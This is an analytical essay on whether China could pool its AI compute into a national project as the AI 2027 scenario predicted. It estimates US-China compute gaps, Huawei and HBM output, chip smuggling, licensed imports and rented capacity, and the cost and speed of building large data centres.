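In *AI 2027*, China's leader committed to the race in mid-2026 and began to merge the country's labs. Some of the setting was accurate. Chinese developers are short of chips and some months behind, and the state has begun to decide who gets the best imported ones. But the scenario's central event, a state-directed merger of the labs, has not happened in public.

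AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has not yet graded this episode. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers only the period up to the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One could use the 65% figure to defend the China episode. The scenario began in April 2025 and had China wake up in mid-2026, about 15 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 15 months become 23, and China would not wake up until about March 2027.

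That defence is somewhat weak, because the 65% is based on measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power, and political decisions may not move at the same pace. The figure also describes 2025, and AI progress has since sped up. FutureSearch reports that by April 2026 two of the scenario's authors had moved their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every four months. If alarm at rapid progress leads governments to pool their chips, China's government has had plenty of reason to do so this year.

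FutureSearch found close parallels to the American half of the scenario but called China "noticeably absent", which it took as evidence that China will matter less than the scenario supposed. The review appeared in April, before the episode was due, and acknowledged that China's activities might be unknown. However, a secret project that used almost half of China's AI compute would be hard to hide, because the companies that gave up their chips would have much less to offer their customers. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reported in September that Chinese AI firms were struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents. Either rising demand or a diversion of chips to the state would explain this shortage. But the government responded by signalling that it might let some of the companies buy another kind of Nvidia chip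 for themselves, which suggests that it was not diverting their chips to a national project.

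## How much compute could China assemble by pooling?

Beijing might yet order its companies to pool their chips. We can roughly estimate how large the pooled effort would be relative to the top American lab from the compute gap between the two countries, the lab's share of American compute, and the share of Chinese compute that the state manages to pool.

### The pooling formula

Suppose the United States has U H100-equivalents in total. If the national compute gap is G, China has U/G. A state effort with a pooled share c then has c × U/G, while a top lab that uses a share s of American compute has s × U. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio r of the pooled effort to the lab:

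r = (c × U/G) / (s × U) = c / (G × s)

At r = 1 the two have equal compute, which requires c = G × s.

If Beijing pools half of China's compute and the top US lab uses a fifth of America's, then c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. With a threefold national gap, r = 0.5 / (3 × 0.2), so the Chinese effort has about 83% as much compute as the lab. With a sixfold gap r falls to 0.42, and with a twelvefold gap to 0.21. To match the lab, Beijing would have to pool 60% of China's compute at a threefold gap and 120%, which is impossible, at a sixfold gap. Pooling can succeed only if the top lab uses less than 1/G of America's compute.

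The American total, U, cancels out, so r depends only on China's pooled chips and one lab's fleet. An error in the estimate of U therefore doesn't affect r, provided that G and s both use the same figure for U.

### The top lab's share is rising

The value of 0.2 for s is a round number, and data for the end of 2025 suggest a lower one. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the most of any lab, followed by 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That would put the American total near 11.5 million of the world's 16 million, and OpenAI's share of the American total at 0.15. If the United States had six times as much compute as China, an effort with half of China's compute would then have had 56% as much as OpenAI.

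These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gets a world total of 16 million by assuming that chips start operating three months after they are sold. A six-month delay would lower the total to 12 million and raise s to 0.2. The estimate for OpenAI also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%. But the lab with the most compute does not always have the best models. If Anthropic counts as the top lab, s falls to 0.10, and half of China's compute would have given a state effort 80% as much compute as Anthropic had.

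OpenAI's share of US compute, s, has probably risen by December 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple during the year and the world's to triple. On that forecast, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 35 million, so s would be 0.2 after all. If the national gap is still sixfold, all the compute available to Chinese organisations would no longer be enough to match OpenAI's.

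The share may keep rising, because the leading labs' revenue lets them rent chips faster than the world's supply grows. In Epoch AI's example, two leaders that together have 20% of the world's compute quadruple it every year while the global stock triples, giving them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this to happen sooner, forecasting that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Epoch AI doubts that the labs can keep growing so fast once they run out of other companies' chips to rent, but a share of 0.3 for the largest lab within a few years would not be surprising.

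The table gives r for a pooled share of one half.

| National compute gap | s = 0.15 (OpenAI, end of 2025) | s = 0.2 (OpenAI, end of 2026, projected) | s = 0.3 (possible later value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

### Why counting chips makes the gap look smaller

Counting chips, rather than adding up their computing power, gives a national gap of three, the gap at which pooling looks most promising. Harithas's projection for CSIS is 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones, a ratio of 3.1. The American figure consists of 13.26 million chips at AI labs and the big cloud companies and about a million at smaller providers. The Chinese figure consists of 790,000 Nvidia A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and B20s, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. These add up to 4.6 million, although the heading of the paper's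 breakdown gives 4.8 million. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Harithas acknowledges that American chips are faster, so the gap in compute is larger than threefold. Kokotajlo and colleagues, in a footnote to *AI 2027*, count a Huawei 910C as 0.4 of an H100 and the H20 and B20 as about a quarter. By this rough conversion, China's 4.6 million chips equal only about 2 million H100s, even if every A800 and H800 counts as a full H100, which is generous to the A800. Epoch AI's totals imply that the average American chip is about as powerful as an H100, so the gap in compute is roughly sevenfold.

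Customs data give a similar result. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power. Chip counts may become even less informative, because the gap in performance per chip could widen. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

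Totals of computing power can still mislead. CSIS compares China's target of 300 exaflops for its national computing network with 8,840 exaflops at the major American labs at the end of 2024, a ratio of almost 30. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.) The American figure assumes four petaflops per H100, the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers when it can skip some of the zeros. At the more usual rating of one petaflop, on 16-bit numbers, the labs had about 2,200 exaflops. Unless the Chinese target uses the same measure as the American figure, the true ratio could be closer to seven.

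Smuggling makes China's total uncertain in any unit. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Using the ends of that range instead of the median of 660,000 would put China's total between 1.6 and 2.9 million, and half of that total between 47% and 84% of OpenAI's fleet. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If those chips use 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as OpenAI's fleet does, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. So China could have considerably more compute than the median suggests, but half its chips would probably still fall short of OpenAI's fleet.

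### Pooling is a one-time gain

Suppose that 20% of China's compute already goes to the kind of work a national effort would do, and the state raises this to 50%. The effort becomes 2.5 times as large. Dean expected the leading lab's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. The time such a lab takes to grow by a factor of 2.5 is

ln 2.5 / ln 3.4 ≈ 0.75 years,

or about nine months. A merger that takes a year to organise would therefore deliver less than the lab adds while the merger is under way.

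Dean's growth rate seems about right or a little low. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that pace would shorten the nine months to eight. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled each year, while Anthropic's has quadrupled, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power has probably grown faster than their spending, since a dollar buys more of it every year.

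The nine months measure only the size of the advantage from pooling, which would last longer if China's own stock kept growing. Dean forecasts that China's total will grow 2.25-fold a year, in line with his forecast for the world. The lab's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, so it gains on the pooled effort by a factor of about 1.5 each year and needs 27 months to cancel out the merger. If the lab's compute quadruples every year while China's triples, it needs a little over three years. That is probably too favorable to China, whose companies' share of the world's AI chips has fallen, according to Epoch AI.

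Once Beijing has pooled half of China's compute into a single AI effort, further pooling can at most double that effort's compute, and only by shutting down every other use of AI in the country. After that, the effort can grow only as fast as China gets new chips.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, Beijing relies mainly on new chips. China has 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year before, and sends over 80% of its new chips to the Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan. By February 2027 the zone has 2 million, or 40% of the national total. Growth in the national stock explains most of this concentration. If a country's stock doubles and 80% of the new chips go to one place, that place ends up with 40% of the total, even if no one gives up existing chips. If the stock triples, the figure is 53%.

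This is the most practical route to a large pooled share, but it would still hurt firms such as ByteDance, because they would get only a fifth of the new supply while demand for their services kept rising. The scenario's figure of 2 million for the zone is also somewhat generous. If the total rose from 3 million in mid-2026 to the 5 million implied by the scenario's February figures, 80% of the increase would be 1.6 million.

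The scenario and its supporting documents give conflicting figures for the zone's compute relative to American labs. A summary by the AI Futures Project puts the zone at 10% of the world's AI compute, "similar to a single top U.S. AI lab". In the scenario itself, OpenBrain, the fictional leader, has twice DeepCent's compute in February 2027, so r is 0.5. In Dean's supplement, the leading company uses an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, which would make r less than 0.3. The 10% also conflicts with the February figures, in which China has 12% of the world's compute and the zone has 40% of China's, or about 5% of the world's total.

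The summary fits late 2027 better. By then Dean expects China to pool 90% of its compute to develop artificial general intelligence, giving the national effort 12% of the world's total. He projects that xAI will also have 12%, Google's AI developers 16%, and OpenAI, which he treats as the leader, 20%. China's effort would have as much compute as one of the top American labs, but only 60% as much as the leader.

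Dean also gives inconsistent figures for the share of China's AI compute that now goes to developing general AI. In one passage, Dean says that Chinese organisations used 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024 and devoted 20% of it to general AI, which is about 3% of the world total. In a later passage, Dean puts the share at 40% and the result at 2% of the world total, but 40% of China's compute would be more than 5%, so only the first pair of numbers is consistent. The starting share matters because raising it to 90% would make the effort 4.5 times as large from a base of 20%, but only 2.25 times as large from 40%. The leader would take about 15 months to grow by the first factor and about 8 months to grow by the second.

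Dean's forecast of total quantities has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold and 16 million were in operation. Twelve per cent of 18 million is 2.2 million, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China. But growth may now be faster than Dean forecast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with Dean's 2.25-fold.

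In a LessWrong discussion titled *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one reader objected that Dean's section on chip production almost completely leaves out China. This is largely true, although the scenario does account for 2 million Huawei chips. A contributor to the scenario replied that Huawei's system costs about twice as much as what American companies can buy for the same performance, and that those companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese companies. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that the United States adds eight to ten times as much compute as China, so the forecast's constant 12% share for China may be too high. The contributor also saw a serious chance that China would overtake the United States in compute after 2030.

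### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

In a December 2026 note for Rhodium Group, Goujon and Reynolds look further ahead. They estimate the national compute gap under two American policies, each with either weak or strong expansion of Chinese chip production.

Under the first policy, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent compute from the big US cloud companies. The gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls by 2030 to fivefold, or to threefold if China also manages to expand its chip output. Under the second policy, the United States strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. The gap in 2027 is then twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it reaches 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly but falls to fivefold if production goes well.

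The table applies the pooling formula to these gaps, again with c = 0.5 and s = 0.2.

| US policy | Year and Chinese chip output | Gap | r with half of China's compute | Pooled share needed to match the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 2027 | 7 | 0.36 | 140% |
| Transactional | 2030, weak | 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Transactional | 2030, strong | 3 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Strict | 2027 | 12 | 0.21 | 240% |
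| Strict | 2030, weak | 17 | 0.15 | 340% |
| Strict | 2030, strong | 5 | 0.50 | 100% |

Pooling could match a top lab only if policy is transactional and Chinese production is strong, and even then only if the largest lab's share of American compute, s, stays at 0.2 until 2030. If that share rose to 40% by then, r would be 0.42, no better than at a sixfold gap today. In 2027, the year that matters most to anyone who expects AI to start building its successors soon, pooling falls well short under either policy.

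The transactional figures also overstate what Beijing could pool. Rhodium counts compute that Chinese firms rent, but a Chinese ministry cannot order an American cloud company to connect its servers to a national project, and the company could cut off a customer that tried to use rented capacity for one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put Chinese remote access at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, before Washington restricted it. In Rhodium's estimate, strict enforcement doubles the gap, which implies that about half of the compute Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027 depends on rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s.

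Rhodium estimates the effects of two deliberately extreme policies but doesn't assign them probabilities. Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either. Under strict enforcement, the difference between weak and strong Chinese chip production changes the 2030 gap by a factor of more than three. Raising the pooled share from 20% to 50% changes r by a factor of 2.5, so by 2030 a successful expansion of chipmaking could help a Chinese national effort more than pooling would.

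## Where can a country under export controls get the chips?

Chinese organisations get AI chips from domestic factories, legal imports, smugglers and data centres abroad that rent them out. ChinaTalk estimated that, by about the start of 2026, they had acquired 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips, 460,000 of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 1.03 million of rented ones, or 2.8 million in all. The 90% interval for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mainly because smuggling and renting leave so few records. An official speech offers a partial check, since it put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure measures 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside the country.

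### Chips made in China

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it, and many Chinese firms can do that. ChinaTalk lists nine companies besides Huawei with AI chips on the market, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon.

A foundry then uses light to print the design onto discs of silicon called wafers, a process known as lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

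Some of the printed chips do not work. Every wafer has defects, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die, the rectangle of silicon that performs the calculations. If defects occur at random with a density D, a die of area A escapes them with probability

yield = e^(−D × A).

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The figure would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei depends on SMIC for the 950, which is probably why it chose a smaller die.

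A working die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is hard to make because a factory has to stack the memory dies reliably. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

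In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. A mistake here wastes all the parts. China has long experience packaging chips for foreign firms, and the US controls leave out many packaging tools.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits output. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The table divides them by type of memory, counting each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8 of one.

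| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM thus supports only about a seventh of the computing power that Huawei will produce this year, and even that estimate may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet and that Huawei would not name the source of its HBM. Huawei stretched the supply by giving half its chips slower memory, which makes them suitable mainly for prefill, the stage of inference that processes the user's prompt.

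Chinese commentators sometimes identify a different bottleneck. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst whom Tao (2026) quotes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, points to the most advanced lithography machines. Both matter, because weak lithography limits the power of each chip and scarce HBM limits the number of chips. HBM matters more at present, as a rough calculation shows. A standard wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies. If 35% work and each chip needs two, a wafer yields about 25 chips, and Huawei's 950s for 2026 require some 3,500 wafers a month. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to about 500,000 such wafers a month. Only a small part of that capacity can print such fine features, and phone chips compete for it, but 1% of the total would be enough. By 2028 the balance should shift towards lithography. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as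 much usable HBM by then as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, down from 73 times. It expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to be nine times Huawei's, up from 2.7 times.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures Feith cites, expects 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. If a B300, one of Nvidia's latest chips, counts as 2.5 H100s, this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for the 950PR alone is close to the top of that range, so the two organisations must disagree about those chips, the stockpile or both.

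Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. It also expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The two forecasts imply about $8,000 a chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either most Ascends sell for much less than a 950DT, or the revenue forecast was based on fewer chips.

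Epoch AI attributes about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce to Huawei. The other chipmakers would then add about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the domestic total to about 1.1 million. That total could be as low as 200,000 if the Institute for Progress is right, or about 1.7 million at the upper end of Epoch AI's estimates.

Huawei has ambitious plans for 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei had split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions and brought the training version forward by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. In early December, Huawei asked prospective customers for one version, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM (Peddie, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, 2026). It plans to present a custom HBM design in February, but the design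 will not add factory capacity.

The plans may therefore produce little extra compute next year. Epoch AI's model implies that Chinese HBM will support about 120,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028. Growth at the same rate in both years would give 350,000 in 2027. Huawei's rivals might add 150,000 with their share of the same memory, and another 750,000 chips with slower memory would add 380,000. The total would be 0.5 to 0.9 million, down from 1.1 million in 2026, because the foreign stockpile will be gone. A faster expansion at CXMT or more smuggled memory could prevent the decline.

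Chinese chipmakers can reach 90% of their domestic market without making more chips if imports fall, so the forecast reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* may be less favorable to them than it sounds.

### Licensed imports

Until 2025, legal imports were largely chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. The most common was the H20. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but their combined computing power equals that of only 224,000 H100s.

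The Institute for Progress estimated that the January licensing rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, mostly the much faster H200s, and that they would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture this year. But Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. The true number probably lies between the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August and the 200,000 that Beijing was considering as a limit.

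Both governments helped keep the number low, but Beijing's part is easier to measure. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. That is 15 times as many as Grunewald thinks have entered, and their combined rated speed is more than two-thirds that of Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China, despite having some export licences.

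### Smuggled chips

The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two calculations. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. Its median estimates are 159,000 for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025.

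Nanos and colleagues of SemiAnalysis think the trade has become much larger. They estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, based partly on private data, but they also cite public trade statistics. China's import figures record where a server was made, while Taiwan's export figures record where it was first sent. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

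This difference alone proves little, because ordinary servers also pass through other countries. Prices are stronger evidence. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade is worth about $11 billion or more this year. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest smuggling indictment contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, $11 billion would buy roughly 620,000.

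The reasoning has several weaknesses. The customs category mixes AI servers with ordinary ones, so analysts have to infer the contents from an average price. Some of the servers may contain licensed H200s, although 40,000 of those would account for less than $1 billion. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check the rest. Nanos and colleagues also call the public figures "infallible", although they acknowledge that mismatches in trade data are normal.

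Converting gigawatts into chips adds more uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million GPUs, or one kilowatt each, which leaves almost no power for cooling and networking if the chips are recent. An estimate based on the power use of OpenAI's fleet is 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but newer chips do more with the same power. Grunewald writes that the servers in the $2.5 billion case would need over 100 megawatts, which implies about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and a total near 2.1 million.

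The lower figure fits the other evidence better. Epoch AI's 660,000 through 2025 and the 620,000 that the trade data suggest for 2026 add up to almost 1.3 million. About 600,000 therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for 2026, though half or twice as many would not be surprising. Epoch AI also examined customs data and found a smaller flow on one route. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

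Nvidia has changed its position on whether its chips are smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December, after SemiAnalysis had published the 1.5-gigawatt figure, that he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, and blamed leaks in a "complicated and vast" supply chain. The "drop in the bucket" remark and the high estimates can both be right. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents this year, so 600,000 smuggled ones would be under 3% of its output but more than half of what all Chinese chipmakers produce.

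### Chips rented abroad

Renting may be the largest of the four sources and is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate adds up known clusters, most of them in Southeast Asia, and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The site that adds the most uncertainty is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government may not have known either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips.

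Before the November rule restricted renting, the Institute for Progress projected about a million rented H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. China began the year with about 2 million H100-equivalents inside the country and will add about 1.7 million by the end of the year. If rented chips overseas make up 30% of the total, there are about 1.6 million of them. A figure between 1 and 1.6 million just before the rule is therefore reasonable. It also fits Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute.

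ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented overseas for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that the delay should not prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre.

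### What each source could add by the end of 2027

The table's 2027 ranges are rough. The lower figure for smuggling applies if tighter enforcement cuts the flow almost to its 2024 level, and the upper figure applies if it continues at the 2026 rate.

| Source | Added in 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | Could add in 2027 | Could Beijing send the chips to one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 1.1 (0.2 to 1.7) | 0.5 to 0.9 | Yes, most easily before delivery |
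| Licensed imports | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.2) | 0 to 1 | Yes, if both governments let them in |
| Smuggled chips | 0.6 (0.3 to 1.2) | 0.2 to 0.6 | Partly |
| Rented chips | Total of 1 to 1.6 in use | From a loss of most of the total to a gain of 1.8 | No |

The three sources that put chips inside China could together add 0.7 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That would raise the country's total from about 3.7 million at the end of 2026 to between 4.4 and 6.2 million at the end of 2027. Even the upper figure is below the roughly 7 million that OpenAI alone could have at the end of 2026.

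Rented compute has the widest range of possible supply. The Institute for Progress expected it to almost triple during 2027 without the new rule, whereas strict enforcement could remove most of what Chinese firms now use. Data centres in the United States may remain an exception because, as Nanos and colleagues note, Chinese companies can legally build them there and use them from abroad. But they would be no safer for a national project than other rented compute.

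New domestic chips are the easiest to redirect. Huawei makes most of them, and the state could tell it where to deliver each batch without taking anything from existing owners. The state could also give Huawei the 25% of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assumes goes to other chip designers, although those designers' customers would then get fewer chips.

The H200s in Hong Kong would be the quickest large addition. Six hundred thousand identical chips, all suitable for training, would make a bigger fleet than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. But the companies that ordered them expect to use them, and sending them all to one state project might breach the licences and lead Washington to block further shipments.

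Smuggled chips are more scattered. Some belong to large clusters, but dealers have also sold them in batches of a few hundred. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Chinese officials may know where many of these machines are, since Chinese customs recorded the imports and selling such chips is legal in China. China Telecom, a state company, already has the B300s in its network. But Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, so a project that gathered them would have to find its own spare parts and engineers.

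## How quickly could the sites, power and money be put in place?

A state with a supply of chips still needs buildings, electricity and money. The fullest estimate of how fast these could be put in place is for the United States, in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). It calculates that if the US government combined private AI compute into one project and funded it on the scale of the Apollo programme, the project could carry out a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

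### An Apollo-sized budget

At its peak, Apollo took about 0.8% of US GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho spend that sum for three years and subtract a fifth for costs other than hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at first, which works out at $45,000 per H100, and 30% more each year. The three budgets therefore buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years of spending at first-year prices:

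0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.

This equals about 17 million H100s. They run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, and Berg and Ho double the speed because the chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho call this 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run, but GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ratio is about 5,700. The larger ratio fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their other method, which extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to reach 27 million H100-equivalents, gives a result close to that figure. The error matters little, since training runs that grow fourfold a year double in size in six months.

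The budget no longer looks extraordinary, because the big American cloud companies planned to spend about three times as much in 2026 without a national project. Washington could still consolidate compute, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project four or five times as much and bring progress forward by about a year.

In China, the supply of chips would limit a build-up before money did. Spending 0.8% of its roughly $20 trillion economy would provide $160 billion a year. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that probably uses Huawei chips and cost an estimated $8.4 billion for 123,000 H100-equivalents, or $68,000 each. At that price, $160 billion would pay for 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, but Chinese factories may make only 0.5 to 0.9 million in 2027. Even the draft plan for $295 billion over five years would pay for about 860,000 a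 year, nearly all of the output at the high end of that range.

The price estimate is very rough. Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt in both Inner Mongolia and Tennessee, so they seem to be based on power use rather than Chinese prices. But if Huawei's chips cost less, the money would exceed the cost of the available chips by even more. The assumed 30% annual improvement is also doubtful because China's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the earlier 910C.

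Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma suggests that Chinese firms can spend less because they also use state-backed data centres. A shortage of chips to buy would also lower their spending.

### How fast builders have worked

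Elon Musk's xAI holds the record for speed. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on its first Memphis cluster began on 24 April 2024, and the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips was running 131 days later. Three-quarters of that capacity came online in the final three weeks, so installing chips takes little time once everything else is ready.

But the company started with an empty Electrolux factory, and the 131 days exclude much of the preparation. The newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything* dates the purchase of the site to December 2023. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's electricity, approved a 150-megawatt grid connection only in November 2024. By then xAI had built its own substation in 97 days and brought in 35 gas turbines.

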